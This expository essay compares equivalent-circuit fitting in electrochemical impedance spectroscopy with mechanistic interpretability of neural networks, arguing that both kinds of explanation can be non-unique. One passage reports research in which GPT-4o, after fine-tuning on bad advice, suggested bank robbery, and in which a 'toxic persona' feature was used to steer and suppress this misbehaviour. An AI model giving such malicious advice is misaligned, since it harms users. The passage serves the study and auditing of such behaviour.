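# Non-unique equivalent circuits in electrochemistry and what they imply for mechanistic explanations of neural networks

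## Impedance, equivalent circuits and explanations of neural networks

Electrochemical impedance spectroscopy is a technique for studying batteries, fuel cells, corroding metals and sensors without taking them apart. An analyst applies a small alternating voltage or current at many frequencies, records the response, and looks for a network of resistors, capacitors and similar elements that would respond the same way. Electrochemists call this network an equivalent circuit and often take its elements to represent physical processes inside the cell.

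*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of an artificial neural network through its internal computations, rather than through its inputs and outputs alone. As with equivalent circuits, a researcher fits a fairly simple description to a complicated system and would like to say that it shows how the system works.

A search found no published work that compares equivalent-circuit modelling in electrochemistry with mechanistic explanation of neural networks. The facts below come from the two separate literatures, and the steps that connect them are untested inferences. Both fields use the word "circuit", so here "equivalent circuit" always means the electrochemist's network, and "subcircuit" means the part of a neural network that interpretability papers call a circuit.

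### What an impedance measurement records

*A Tutorial on Electrochemical Impedance Spectroscopy* (Orazem and Tribollet, 2020) introduces the method with a black box, whose contents the experimenter cannot see. The experimenter applies an input, measures the output, and learns about the contents from the relation between the two. For an electrode, the input is usually a voltage that oscillates around a steady value, and the output is the current. If the oscillation is small enough, the cell responds linearly, so the current oscillates at the same frequency as the voltage and differs only in size and timing. The impedance Z expresses both differences as one complex number at each frequency. Its magnitude is the voltage amplitude divided by the current amplitude, and its angle is the phase shift between the voltage and the current.

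*Electrochemical impedance spectroscopy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual settings as an oscillation of around 10 millivolts and frequencies from 10 kilohertz down to 10 millihertz, with seven to ten points for each tenfold step. A spectrum therefore contains about forty to sixty complex numbers. At the lowest frequency, a single cycle lasts 100 seconds, and the cell has to stay the same throughout, so a battery's charge must not drift during the measurement. It is also hard to insert a reference electrode into a battery, so experimenters usually measure between the two terminals and get the total impedance of everything between them.

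Most of what follows uses only two circuit elements, the resistor and the capacitor. In a resistor, the current is proportional to the voltage at every instant, so the impedance is the resistance R at every frequency. A capacitor with capacitance C passes current only while its voltage is changing, according to I = C dV/dt. For a voltage proportional to e^(iωt), where ω is 2π times the frequency, taking the derivative multiplies by iω. This gives I = iωCV, so the capacitor's impedance is Z = 1/(iωC) = −i/(ωC). It is purely imaginary, and its magnitude is large at low frequencies and small at high ones.

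If the two elements sit in parallel, they share a voltage and their currents add. Dividing the voltage V by the total current V/R + iωCV gives

Z = R/(1 + iωRC).

Electrochemists plot such a function in the complex plane, with the real part x running to the right and the imaginary part, its sign reversed, running upwards as y. (Capacitors make the imaginary part negative, and the reversal keeps the curve above the axis.) Separating the two parts gives

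x = R/(1 + ω²R²C²) and y = ωR²C/(1 + ω²R²C²).

Squaring and adding them yields x² + y² = R²/(1 + ω²R²C²), which equals Rx. This rearranges to

(x − R/2)² + y² = (R/2)²,

the equation of a circle of radius R/2 centred on the real axis. Since y is never negative, the impedance traces only the upper half. At very low frequencies the capacitor blocks and all the current takes the resistor, so the curve ends at x = R. At very high frequencies the capacitor lets current through almost freely and the curve runs into the origin. The top of the arc lies where ωRC = 1. The product RC is the time constant of the pair, the time in which it relaxes after a disturbance, and the analyst can read it from the frequency at the top. This picture is the Nyquist plot, the commonest way of showing impedance data.

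### From a semicircle to a chemical process

The simplest case is a metal electrode in a solution, with one reaction that passes electrons between the metal and a dissolved substance. Ions moving through the solution meet an ordinary resistance, Rs. At the surface, charge in the metal faces a layer of ions of the opposite charge, and the two layers store charge much as the plates of a capacitor do. This is the double-layer capacitance, Cdl. The reaction also resists the current, because electrons cross the surface only at a finite rate, and electrochemists call that the charge-transfer resistance, Rct. Current that arrives at the surface can either charge the double layer or drive the reaction, so Cdl and Rct belong in parallel, with Rs in series:

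Z = Rs + Rct/(1 + iωRctCdl).

The plot is the same semicircle moved to the right by Rs. Its left end gives Rs, its width gives Rct, and the frequency at its top then gives Cdl. The main attraction of the technique is that it gives all three values separately. Orazem and Tribollet point out that a steady voltage would have given only the sum Rs + Rct and no information about the capacitance.

They also give values for a disk electrode of 0.25 cm radius with a capacitance of 20 microfarads per square centimetre. With their values for the solution and the reaction, Rs is about 2 ohm cm² and Rct about 26, so the semicircle should run from 2 to 28 ohm cm², with its top near 310 hertz. Diffusion of the reacting substance has a characteristic frequency of 0.4 hertz and would appear separately, at low frequencies.

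An analyst working with real data has to choose a circuit. *Robust interpretation of electrochemical impedance spectra using numerical complex analysis* (George and Brenneis, 2025) describes the standard approach, in which the analyst proposes a hypothetical circuit from experience or intuition and then fits it to the data. Instrument makers also publish suggested circuits. Autolab's *Electrochemical Impedance Spectroscopy (EIS) Part 4* offers a resistor and capacitor in series for a metal under an undamaged coating, the three-element circuit above for corrosion, and two of those three-element circuits in series for a battery. Habit also influences the choice. In *A Guide to Recognizing Your Electrochemical Impedance Spectra*, Lazanas and Prieto Simón (2025) complain that most works in biosensing treat the Randles circuit, which adds an element for diffusion to the three-element circuit,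 as "a panacea for all electrochemical systems".

The fitting itself is routine. Software adjusts the element values until the circuit's impedance comes as close as possible to the measured one, using the real and imaginary parts together. If the analyst knows the noise level σ at each frequency, the measure of closeness is a weighted chi-squared:

χ² = Σ [(x_measured − x_circuit)²/σx² + (y_measured − y_circuit)²/σy²],

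with the sum running over the frequencies. Otherwise, as the impedance primer by Wang and colleagues describes, the analyst compares the two curves by eye.

Harrington and van den Driessche (2011), in *Mechanism and equivalent circuits in electrochemical impedance spectroscopy*, regard the physical meaning of each element in the three-element circuit as clear and generally accepted: one value characterizes the solution, one the reaction and one the interface. Near equilibrium, the charge-transfer resistance is Rct = RT/(nFi₀), where R is the gas constant, T the temperature, n the number of electrons, F Faraday's constant and i₀ the exchange current density, a measure of how fast the reaction runs in both directions at once. A width of 26 ohm cm² on the plot therefore corresponds to an exchange current density of 1 milliampere per square centimetre. The review *Parameterising continuum level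 Li-ion battery models & the LiionDB database* (2021) explains that battery researchers use the same method to obtain charge-transfer resistances, capacitances and diffusion timescales for each electrode, which are parameters for physical models of the whole battery.

Harrington and van den Driessche are much less confident about more complicated cells, where they think elements rarely correspond simply to processes. They report that some electrochemists work out reaction mechanisms and compare the predicted impedance with the data directly, without any equivalent circuit, while others fit equivalent circuits and make no mechanistic claim about the values. The second group uses the circuit as a "measurement model", a compact summary of the data that can be excellent whatever is happening at the electrode.

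### Features and subcircuits in neural networks

A language model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers can inspect all of these numbers, unlike the inside of a battery, but the numbers are hard to interpret one at a time. Barez and colleagues report that a single neuron, which contributes one number to a list, often responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. Interpretability researchers have therefore looked for units that are easier to interpret.

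A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small extra network for finding them. It takes a list of activations h and computes from it a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild h by adding up a few directions from a dictionary, one direction for each nonzero entry of z. In the standard version, training adjusts the SAE to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

averaged over a large body of text. Here ĥ is the rebuilt list and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z. The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction. The other penalizes activity in the dictionary, and the researcher sets its strength λ. Each direction in the finished dictionary is a feature. To find out what concept it might represent, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they have in common, by hand or with another language model. They may also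 put ĥ in place of h inside the original network and see how far its predictions deteriorate.

One well-known feature comes from OpenAI. Researchers had noticed that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it malicious on unrelated subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for instance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) applied an SAE with 2.1 million features to the model's middle layer before and after such training. They took the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most on 44 test questions and tried steering with each one, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model runs. Ten features stood out, and they named the strongest "toxic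 persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) have since found similar features in four open-weight models and used them to increase and reduce misalignment.

A subcircuit describes a computation, whereas a feature describes what a network represents at one place. To find a subcircuit, researchers treat the network as a graph and look for a small part of it that produces some behaviour. The graph's nodes are components (neurons, attention heads or sometimes SAE features), and its edges are the connections that carry information between them. The main tool is ablation, in which researchers overwrite a component's activation with a neutral value, run the rest of the computation and measure the change in the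 output. The neutral value may be zero, the component's average activation over many texts, or its activation on a different input.

Faithfulness is how closely the subcircuit reproduces the full network's output when the researcher ablates everything outside it. Barez and colleagues call this property sufficiency, and say that a subcircuit often counts as faithful only if it is also necessary, meaning that ablating it damages the behaviour. They add that subcircuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

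Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give an unusually clean example. They trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the connections to be zero. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. They searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the error on this task below a fixed target while every other node was frozen at its average, and arrived at a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. Ablating only the few nodes of a subcircuit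 severely damaged performance. Gao and colleagues write that they are "confident" that this is how the model closes strings on the examples in the task.

### The two inferences side by side

| | Equivalent circuit | SAE features | Subcircuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Impedance at a few dozen frequencies | Activations at one place in the network, over a large body of text | The network's outputs on a task, with and without ablations |
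| Family of models | Networks of resistors, capacitors and similar elements | Dictionaries of a chosen size, few directions active at a time | Subsets of the network's nodes and edges |
| Criterion of fit | Small chi-squared | Small reconstruction error at low activity | Small loss of performance with few nodes or edges |
| Reading | This resistance is the electron-transfer reaction | This direction is a toxic persona | These nodes detect the quotation mark and copy its type |

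The columns correspond only roughly. The nodes of a subcircuit are parts of the network, whereas nobody supposes that a battery contains the resistors in its equivalent circuit. An SAE falls in between, since its dictionary is a separate object that researchers train on the network's activations. Interpretability researchers can also intervene on any component, and the steering experiments at OpenAI already went beyond fitting a model to data.

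Still, the inference has the same structure in every column of the table. The analyst chooses a family of models before fitting, and the fit selects one member of it. The fitting criterion compares only numbers and has no term for electrons crossing a surface, a persona or the detection of a quotation mark. The last row therefore always requires a further step, which the analyst takes on other grounds. The electrochemist relies on chemistry, since, according to Autolab's note, nobody can assign the elements properly without enough information about what is happening at the interface. The interpretability researcher relies on the texts that activate a feature, or on whether the algorithm makes sense.

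Some uses don't require the further step. A measurement model can summarize a spectrum, and a steering direction can be useful to someone who doesn't know what it represents. The step matters when people rely on the interpretation. A battery simulation that takes its reaction rate from Rct will be wrong if the width of the semicircle reflects some other process. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose interpretability audits as an early warning of misbehaviour in models, but an alarm on the toxic-persona feature depends on the assumption that future misbehaviour will involve that feature.

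A good fit shows that the proposed mechanism could have produced the data. To conclude that it did, one needs some reason to think that no other mechanism would have fitted as well. Electrochemists have long known that different equivalent circuits can fit the same data equally well.

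## Different equivalent circuits with identical impedance

Suppose a sealed box contains two resistors in series, and an experimenter can reach only the two outer terminals. The impedance is R₁ + R₂ at every frequency. If it is 100 ohms, the resistors could be 50 and 50 ohms, or 99 and 1, and a better instrument wouldn't help distinguish these cases. BioLogic's *ZSim and ZFit as learning tools. Part VII*, a tutorial from an instrument maker, opens with a similar case to explain identifiability. A parameter is identifiable if perfect data of the given kind would determine its value uniquely. Here the sum R₁ + R₂ is identifiable, but the separate resistances are not.

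Two models are distinguishable if some possible measurement of the given kind would come out differently under them. When the element values are unknown, two circuit layouts are indistinguishable if, for any values in one, some values in the other give the same impedance at every frequency. For example, a box with one resistor is indistinguishable from a box with two in series. Identifiability therefore doesn't guarantee distinguishability, since the value of the single resistor is identifiable but the experimenter still can't tell which box they are measuring.

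Both notions assume noise-free readings at any number of frequencies. A parameter is practically identifiable if the noisy, finite data available fix it within useful limits. If a one-picofarad capacitor is placed in parallel with one of two 50-ohm resistors, the two resistances become identifiable in principle, because at very high frequencies the capacitor bypasses its resistor and leaves only the other. This happens at around 3 gigahertz, so an experimenter whose instrument stops at 100 kilohertz can still determine only the sum.

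Walter and Pronzato (1996), in *On the identifiability and distinguishability of nonlinear parametric models*, recommend testing for both properties whenever the parameters have a physical meaning. Berthier, Diard and colleagues (1996), in *Identifiability and distinguishability concepts in electrochemistry*, complained that electrochemists did not yet treat these tests as a mandatory step before fitting.

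### One impedance, three circuits

Two resistors in series are an easy case, because anyone can see the problem in the drawing. The following example is less obvious. Circuit A, which George and Brenneis use to demonstrate their method, has two resistor–capacitor pairs in series. One pair is 1 Ω in parallel with 1 F, and the other is 1 Ω in parallel with 2 F. (No ordinary cell has such values, but they keep the arithmetic short.) Writing s for iω, each pair contributes R/(1 + RCs), so

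Z = 1/(1 + s) + 1/(1 + 2s) = (2 + 3s)/((1 + s)(1 + 2s)).

Anyone who has only this fraction can construct other circuits from it. The method needs two rules: impedances add in series, and their reciprocals, called admittances, add in parallel. A capacitor C has the admittance Cs. Turning Z over and multiplying out the product gives the admittance of the whole circuit, and one step of long division splits it:

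1/Z = (1 + 3s + 2s²)/(2 + 3s) = (2/3)s + (1 + (5/3)s)/(2 + 3s).

The term (2/3)s is the admittance of a 0.667 F capacitor. That capacitor therefore sits in parallel with something whose admittance is the remaining fraction. Turning the remaining fraction over makes it an impedance again, and a further division gives

(2 + 3s)/(1 + (5/3)s) = 1.8 + 0.2/(1 + (5/3)s).

The last term has the form R/(1 + RCs), with R = 0.2 Ω and RC = 5/3 s, so it is the impedance of a 0.2 Ω resistor in parallel with an 8.33 F capacitor. The 1.8 is a 1.8 Ω resistor in series with that pair, which gives circuit B.

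Circuit C starts from the same 0.667 F capacitor and treats the remaining admittance differently. At s = 0 that admittance is 1/2, which a 2 Ω resistor in parallel would supply. Subtracting it leaves

(1 + (5/3)s)/(2 + 3s) − 1/2 = (s/6)/(2 + 3s),

and turning this over gives 18 + 12/s, which is the impedance of 18 Ω in series with a capacitor of 1/12 F, or 0.0833 F.

| Circuit | Arrangement | Z at s = 1 |
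|---|---|---|
| A | (1 Ω parallel 1 F) in series with (1 Ω parallel 2 F) | 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833 |
| B | 0.667 F in parallel with [1.8 Ω in series with (0.2 Ω parallel 8.33 F)] | 1/(0.667 + 1/1.875) = 0.833 |
| C | 0.667 F in parallel with 2 Ω and with [18 Ω in series with 0.0833 F] | 1/(0.667 + 0.5 + 1/30) = 0.833 |

The three circuits have the same impedance at every frequency because each step of the division is exact; a single matching value only checks the arithmetic. At ω = 1 radian per second, a frequency that an instrument can apply, all three have an impedance of 0.7 − 0.9i ohms. Every element value is also positive, so each circuit could be built from real parts, and there is no mathematical reason to reject B or C.

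An analyst who reads the circuit elements as physical processes will draw different conclusions from each circuit. The two resistances are equal in A, but one is nine times the other in B. C contains an 18 Ω resistor, although the whole circuit's resistance to direct current is only 2 Ω. The layouts also suggest different chemistry. Two pairs in series fit two interfaces, such as the two electrodes of a battery, each with its own reaction and double layer. B fits a single electrode, with the 0.667 F as its double layer, the 1.8 Ω as its charge-transfer resistance, and the inner pair as a slower part of the same reaction. Since the exchange current density is inversely proportional to the charge-transfer resistance, an analyst who takes 1.8 Ω instead of 1 Ω also concludes that the reaction is slower by a factor of 1.8.

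The disagreement is so large here because the time constants in A, 1 second and 2 seconds, are close together. BioLogic's *ZSim and ZFit as learning tools. Part VI* gives an example with the same layout as A but time constants of 9 and 325 milliseconds, from 150 Ω in parallel with 60 microfarads and 325 Ω in parallel with 1 millifarad. Repeating the division for these values gives a type B circuit with resistances of about 168 and 307 Ω, so an analyst who chose the wrong layout would be off by 12% on the smaller resistance and 6% on the larger. When the time constants are this far apart, there are frequencies at which the slow capacitor already passes current freely and the fast one hardly passes any, and there both circuits behave roughly like their first resistor alone. Well-separated semicircles therefore make the resistances less sensitive to the choice of layout, but they don't help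 an analyst choose, because both layouts still fit the data exactly equally well.

### How many circuits fit

Circuits A, B and C belong to a known group of four. BioLogic's tutorial refers for the general result to Fletcher's *Tables of Degenerate Electrical Networks* (1994), a catalogue made for electrochemists. Four layouts of two resistors and two capacitors have impedances of the form

Z = K(1 + a₁s)/(1 + b₁s + b₂s²),

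and the four element values are just enough to set the four numbers K, a₁, b₁ and b₂. The remaining member, for the example above, is 2 Ω in parallel with a branch that holds 0.75 F in series with a pair of 0.222 Ω and 6 F.

The same thing happens with measured data. BioLogic's *ZFit and equivalent electrical circuits (EIS Equivalent Circuit) Battery* describes fits to a spectrum recorded between 1 hertz and 100 kilohertz on one of the company's test boxes. All four layouts fitted with practically the same chi-squared. The formulae for converting values from one layout to another also worked very well. From the fit of the B layout, they predicted 192.0 Ω for a resistor in the C layout, and fitting the C layout directly gave 191.9 Ω. The box consists mainly of two transistors, which the company uses to imitate a metal with a protective oxide film, yet none of the four circuits contains a transistor.

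Autolab's *Electrochemical Impedance Spectroscopy (EIS) Part 5* warns customers about the same problem and gives three circuits that fit a spectrum of two semicircles equally well.

George and Brenneis counted the alternatives for a slightly larger circuit. They built a library of all 440 circuits that can be made by connecting up to five resistors and capacitors in series and parallel. They then computed a test spectrum from one five-element circuit at 101 frequencies between 1 hertz and 1 megahertz, and tried to recover the circuit from that spectrum.

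Their method uses the poles and zeros of the impedance. A zero is a value of s at which the fraction's numerator is zero, and a pole is one at which the denominator is zero. Circuits A, B and C all have poles at s = −1 and s = −1/2 and a zero at s = −2/3. These values lie outside the range that an instrument can apply, but an algorithm can still find them by fitting a ratio of two polynomials to the measured points. For circuit A, it needed 30 points and recovered the poles and the zero to the precision of the computer. The method is attractive because the analyst doesn't have to guess a circuit beforehand.

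The test spectrum had two poles and two zeros, as do 48 circuits in the library. George and Brenneis excluded the circuits that always have a pole or a zero at s = 0, since the test spectrum had none there. The ten remaining circuits all reproduced the spectrum exactly with suitable element values. The match is not a coincidence, because each circuit has five adjustable values (three resistors and two capacitors) and the spectrum is determined by five numbers (two poles, two zeros and an overall factor).

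An analyst who had perfect data and knew that the box held at most five resistors and capacitors would still be left with nine wrong circuits and the right one. Without the limit on size, the list is endless, if only because one can replace any resistor with two in series. George and Brenneis chose resistors and capacitors as the simplest case, arguing that if recovery fails here, more complicated elements won't make it succeed. That isn't quite right, because one such element can distinguish circuits that have identical impedance when built with ordinary capacitors.

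### Several solutions within one circuit

Even when the layout is settled, more than one set of values may fit. In circuit A, exchanging the two pairs leaves the impedance unchanged, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. In BioLogic's example, fits of a two-pair circuit from different starting guesses gave either 150 Ω in the first pair and 325 Ω in the second, or the reverse, with identical chi-squared. In a circuit of type B, the two resistors play different roles, so exchanging them changes the spectrum and the fit has only one solution.

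Alavi, Mahdi and colleagues (2015), in *Identifiability of generalised Randles circuit models*, worked this out for a longer chain that battery engineers often use. It has a resistor R∞, then n resistor–capacitor pairs, then a capacitor Cw, all in series:

Z = R∞ + Σ Rᵢ/(1 + RᵢCᵢs) + 1/(Cws).

A model is globally identifiable if exactly one set of parameters gives its impedance, locally identifiable if finitely many do, and unidentifiable if infinitely many do. (BioLogic instead calls the second case "locally structurally unidentifiable".) The chain with one pair is globally identifiable. With n pairs, where n is at least two, it is only locally identifiable and has n! solutions, so two pairs have two solutions and four pairs have 24.

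The proof uses the poles of Z. Each pair contributes a pole at s = −1/(RᵢCᵢ). Perfect data determine every pole and its coefficient, which together give the resistance and capacitance of each pair, but they don't determine how the pairs are numbered in the drawing. Numbering the pairs by time constant, say from shortest to longest, picks out one solution and makes the chain globally identifiable. The argument also requires the time constants to differ. If two pairs have the same time constant, their terms merge into (R₁ + R₂)/(1 + τs), and the data determine the sum of the resistances but not their individual values, as with two resistors in series.

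For many purposes the swap is harmless because it only exchanges names. It matters if the analyst has decided that the first pair represents the positive electrode. Sorting the pairs by time constant then gives a definite assignment, but the assignment follows only from the sorting rule, since the spectrum contains no evidence about which electrode is slower.

BioLogic concludes that users should prefer the B layout because its fit doesn't depend on the starting guess. This is sensible advice on fitting, though sorting the pairs in A would also remove that dependence. But it gives no reason to believe that the B layout matches the cell's physical structure. If the cell in the example above really consists of two equal interfaces in series, two laboratories that both use B will agree on the same wrong ratio of nine.

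### Constant phase elements

Real electrodes seldom give perfect semicircles on a Nyquist plot. Their surfaces are rough, porous or uneven, so the arcs are flattened. Electrochemists account for this with a constant phase element (CPE), whose impedance is 1/(Qsᵅ). The CPE is an ordinary capacitor when the exponent α is 1. For smaller values, the voltage lags the current by α times 90 degrees at every frequency, hence the name.

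*Distinguishability of equivalent circuits containing CPEs* (Berthier, Diard and Michel, 2001) replaces both capacitors in each of the four layouts above with CPEs. If the two CPE exponents are equal, the circuits remain indistinguishable, and the paper lists the 12 formulae that convert each layout into each of the others. If the exponents differ, the circuits become distinguishable, "at least theoretically".

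The formulae in a later reference work make it fairly easy to see why. Diard and Le Gorrec (2020), in *Handbook of Electrochemical Impedance Spectroscopy. Electrical Circuits Containing CPEs*, write out the impedance of each layout. For two pairs in series, the numerator of the fraction is

R₁ + R₂ + R₂τ₁s^α₁ + R₁τ₂s^α₂,

where τ is R times Q for each pair. For the B layout it is

R₁ + R₂ + Q₂R₁R₂s^α₂.

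If the exponents are equal, the last two terms of the upper expression contain the same power of s and combine, so both numerators have the same form. Calling that power p reduces the problem to the earlier one with capacitors. If the exponents differ, the series circuit has a term that the B layout lacks, and no choice of resistances will produce it.

This helps only if the circuit has at least two such elements. Diard and Le Gorrec also compare a resistor in series with a resistor–CPE pair to a resistor in parallel with a resistor–CPE branch. They call the two circuits distinguishable when their exponents differ. But an analyst fits the exponent along with the other parameters, so whichever circuit generated the data, the other will match it exactly with the same exponent.

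CPEs don't prevent an analyst from finding unique values within a given layout. Alavi, Mahdi and colleagues (2015), in *Structural Identifiability Analysis of Fractional Order Models with Applications in Battery Systems*, extended their analysis to chains of resistor–CPE pairs. They found that perfect data are consistent with only one set of parameter values, exponents included, for a single pair, and with finitely many sets for a longer chain.

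### Noise and a limited range of frequencies

The qualifier "at least theoretically" matters because noise can make the circuits indistinguishable. Poihipi, Scott and Dunn report in *Distinguishability of Battery Equivalent-Circuit Models Containing CPEs* that Berthier, Diard and Michel tested their own result by computing spectra, adding noise of 0, 1, 2.5 or 5%, and fitting the four layouts. They could tell the circuits apart without noise, but not once the noise exceeded 1%.

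Poihipi and colleagues suspected that the earlier result was partly due to the test's frequency range, which went no lower than 16 hertz. Batteries charge and discharge over hours or days, so the relevant frequencies go down to millionths of a hertz. They repeated the test over a much wider range with six battery models, which had from three to eight parameters, and generated the data from the model with eight. Without noise, only that model fitted perfectly. With 1% noise, the models with three, four and five parameters were still clearly worse, but those with six, seven and eight were indistinguishable. They expected this to happen at about 0.5% noise, based on the size of the noise-free errors.

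When models tie, their rule is to take the simplest, so they chose the one with six parameters. They acknowledge that the data don't justify the more complicated model, "even if that model might be more correct". In this test it was more correct, because they had used it to generate the data. The rule protects the analyst against fitting noise, but it doesn't identify the true circuit and can reliably miss it.

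The wider frequency range did help on real cells, but it required slow measurements. At the lowest frequency, half a millionth of a hertz, one cycle takes about 23 days. The chosen models had five parameters for one commercial lithium-ion cell and six for another, whose data were noisier but covered more frequencies.

Even without noise, recovering the element values can be hard. Alavi and colleagues simulated a chain with two pairs, which in theory has a unique solution once the time constants are ordered, and estimated its elements 100 times from random starting guesses. They discarded implausible results, nine of them in the noise-free case. For a resistor with a true value of 0.2 Ω, the remaining noise-free estimates averaged 0.188 Ω with a standard deviation of 0.039 Ω, about a fifth of the true value. Adding noise at a tenth of the signal's amplitude raised the standard deviation only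 to 0.045 Ω, so most of the scatter came from the estimation procedure. Noise had a much larger effect on Cw, nearly doubling the spread of its estimates.

Some circuits have different impedances in theory but are so close in practice that people have treated them as the same. The Randles circuit puts its diffusion element in series with the charge-transfer resistance, and the double-layer capacitor in parallel with both. George and Brenneis describe how electrochemists have used it interchangeably with a circuit in which the diffusion element is in series with the rest of the circuit. The diffusion element has impedance W/√(iω), where W is the Warburg coefficient, and the two circuits' impedances approach each other as the product of W and the capacitance C goes to zero. Their poles are quite different even when this product is small, so in principle a sufficiently precise measurement would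 distinguish the circuits.

The coin cell in the same paper shows how these difficulties affect a quantity that battery researchers want to know. George and Brenneis used a small lithium-ion test cell with the same porous cathode on both sides. The electrolyte contained no lithium, so ions could move through the pores without entering the active material. The aim in such an experiment is to find the ionic resistance R_ion of the pores. From it, researchers calculate the tortuosity, a measure of how winding the ions' path through the electrode is. The standard formula for a porous electrode is

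Z_pore = √(R_ion/(Q(iω)ᵅ)) · coth √(R_ion Q(iω)ᵅ),

and the rest of the cell adds an unknown impedance M. George and Brenneis took Q and α from the low-frequency data, tried different values of R_ion, subtracted Z_pore from the measured spectrum each time, and looked at what was left for M.

Values of R_ion from about 80 to 110 Ω all worked about equally well, because a slightly different M compensated for any change in R_ion. George and Brenneis attribute the difficulty to resistance in M that adds to the low-frequency signal. At low frequencies the formula for the pores reduces to 1/(Q(iω)ᵅ) + R_ion/3, so the ionic resistance acts as a resistor of R_ion/3 in series with the resistance in M. For R_ion = 90 Ω, these two resistances are 30 Ω and, from the fitted M, about 76 Ω. Raising R_ion from 80 to 110 Ω adds only 10 Ω to the pore contribution, which a small change in M can offset. This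 resembles the sealed box with two resistors, except that measurements between 1 and 100 hertz do give some information about how the total resistance is split. George and Brenneis advise measuring with particular care in that range.

Tortuosity is proportional to R_ion, so its highest acceptable value is also nearly 1.4 times its lowest. George and Brenneis want researchers to report this uncertainty with the tortuosity and to document the fitting algorithm, since different algorithms may return different values within the range. They set the limits of 80 and 110 Ω where they began to see the curves deviate from the data. These limits aren't a statistical confidence interval, and the method doesn't explicitly account for noise.

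The layout of M was also ambiguous. For a fixed R_ion, two minimal circuits gave the same formula. One has a resistor in series with a parallel resistor–CPE pair, and the other has a resistor in parallel with a series resistor–CPE branch. Letting the CPE exponent vary does not distinguish them. By the conversion formulae of Diard and Le Gorrec, the fitted values correspond to resistances of about 34 and 42 Ω in the first circuit and about 76 and 62 Ω in the second.

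Fitting a model of the battery's physics instead of a circuit removes the arbitrary layouts, but the data may still determine only combinations of the parameters. In *Identifiability and parameter estimation of the single particle lithium-ion battery model*, Bizeray, Kim and colleagues studied a standard simplified model in which one spherical particle represents each electrode. After grouping the physical constants, they found that only six independent parameters remain, apart from the curves that relate each electrode's voltage to its charge. Measurements of current and voltage depend on the separate constants only through these groups, just as they depend on R₁ and R₂ only through the sum R₁ + R₂.

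### A contest to classify 9,300 spectra

Choosing a circuit by hand takes time, so companies with thousands of spectra would like to automate it. QuantumScape, a developer of solid-state batteries, supplied about 9,300 labelled spectra for a hackathon in March 2022, where the task was to identify which of nine circuits each spectrum came from. QuantumScape had computed the spectra from circuits with randomly drawn element values and had added no noise, so the correct circuits were known, which is not usually the case. Schaeffer, Gasper and colleagues (2023) published the data, the best methods from the contest and some later work in *Machine Learning Benchmarks for the Classification of Equivalent Circuit Models*.

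The best program used a large collection of decision trees and reached an F1 score of 0.50 on the spectra held back for testing. The F1 score combines the share of a class that the program finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The program recognized about 210 of 226 spectra from a circuit with two Gerischer elements, which describe diffusion combined with a chemical reaction, but only 64 of 226 from a chain of three resistor–CPE pairs. It misclassified 40 of the three-pair spectra as coming from a chain of two pairs and 51 as coming from a chain of four.

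These mistakes occur because a chain of three pairs becomes a chain of two when one of its resistances is very small, and nearly does so when two time constants are close. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the larger circuits probably generated spectra that a smaller one would fit. The label on such a spectrum correctly records the circuit QuantumScape used to generate it, but an analyst could not be expected to identify that circuit from the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues call the identifiability of the labels a key remaining challenge.

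Not all of the errors are of this kind. A simpler program scored 0.38 on the same spectra, so the method made a difference, and a better one than the winner may exist. The organizers also reduced every spectrum to 30 points between 10 hertz and 100 kilohertz, which discarded the low frequencies where some circuits differ. The score of 0.50 therefore doesn't estimate the best possible score. But when Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the test spectra, the curves that the winning program had assigned to one circuit looked more alike than the curves that came from one circuit, although the plots left out frequency and overall size.

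## Different subcircuits that reproduce the same network behaviour

Whether subcircuits are identifiable in the same sense depends on the kind of measurement. The usual one is the faithfulness test, which compares the outputs of the isolated subcircuit with those of the full network on a task's inputs. If several subcircuits reproduce the network's outputs, this test cannot single out one explanation, however many inputs the researcher tries.

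Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether interpretability researchers' criteria guarantee a unique explanation. They used networks small enough that they could try every subcircuit, which nobody can do with a language model.

### Every subcircuit of a very small network

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, so it should output 1 when exactly one input is 1. To explain the network fully, researchers need to find where in it the computation happens and what sequence of logic gates the computation follows. They can look for either first, and Méloux and colleagues tested both orders.

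The "where-then-what" strategy first finds subcircuits that reproduce the network's behaviour, then interprets them. The search tested every subcircuit by deleting the rest of the network and measuring the circuit error, which is the fraction of inputs on which the subcircuit and the full network disagree. The error was zero for 85 subcircuits. The second step looked for readings of each of these. A reading assigns every neuron a logic gate and a threshold that divides its activations into 0s and 1s. It is consistent if the gates, applied to the 0s and 1s in one layer, always produce those in the next. The 85 subcircuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the same tiny network.

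In the "what-then-where" approach, researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that hold its intermediate results. One algorithm for XOR is "at least one input is 1, and not both are". To test it, researchers take the value of "at least one" from a run on one pair of inputs and insert it while the algorithm runs on another pair. They make the same substitution in the network, using the neurons that supposedly hold this value. If the algorithm and the network give the same output for every combination of inputs, the algorithm is causally aligned with the network. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the example network. Both aligned perfectly, and there were 159 ways of assigning their intermediate values to neurons.

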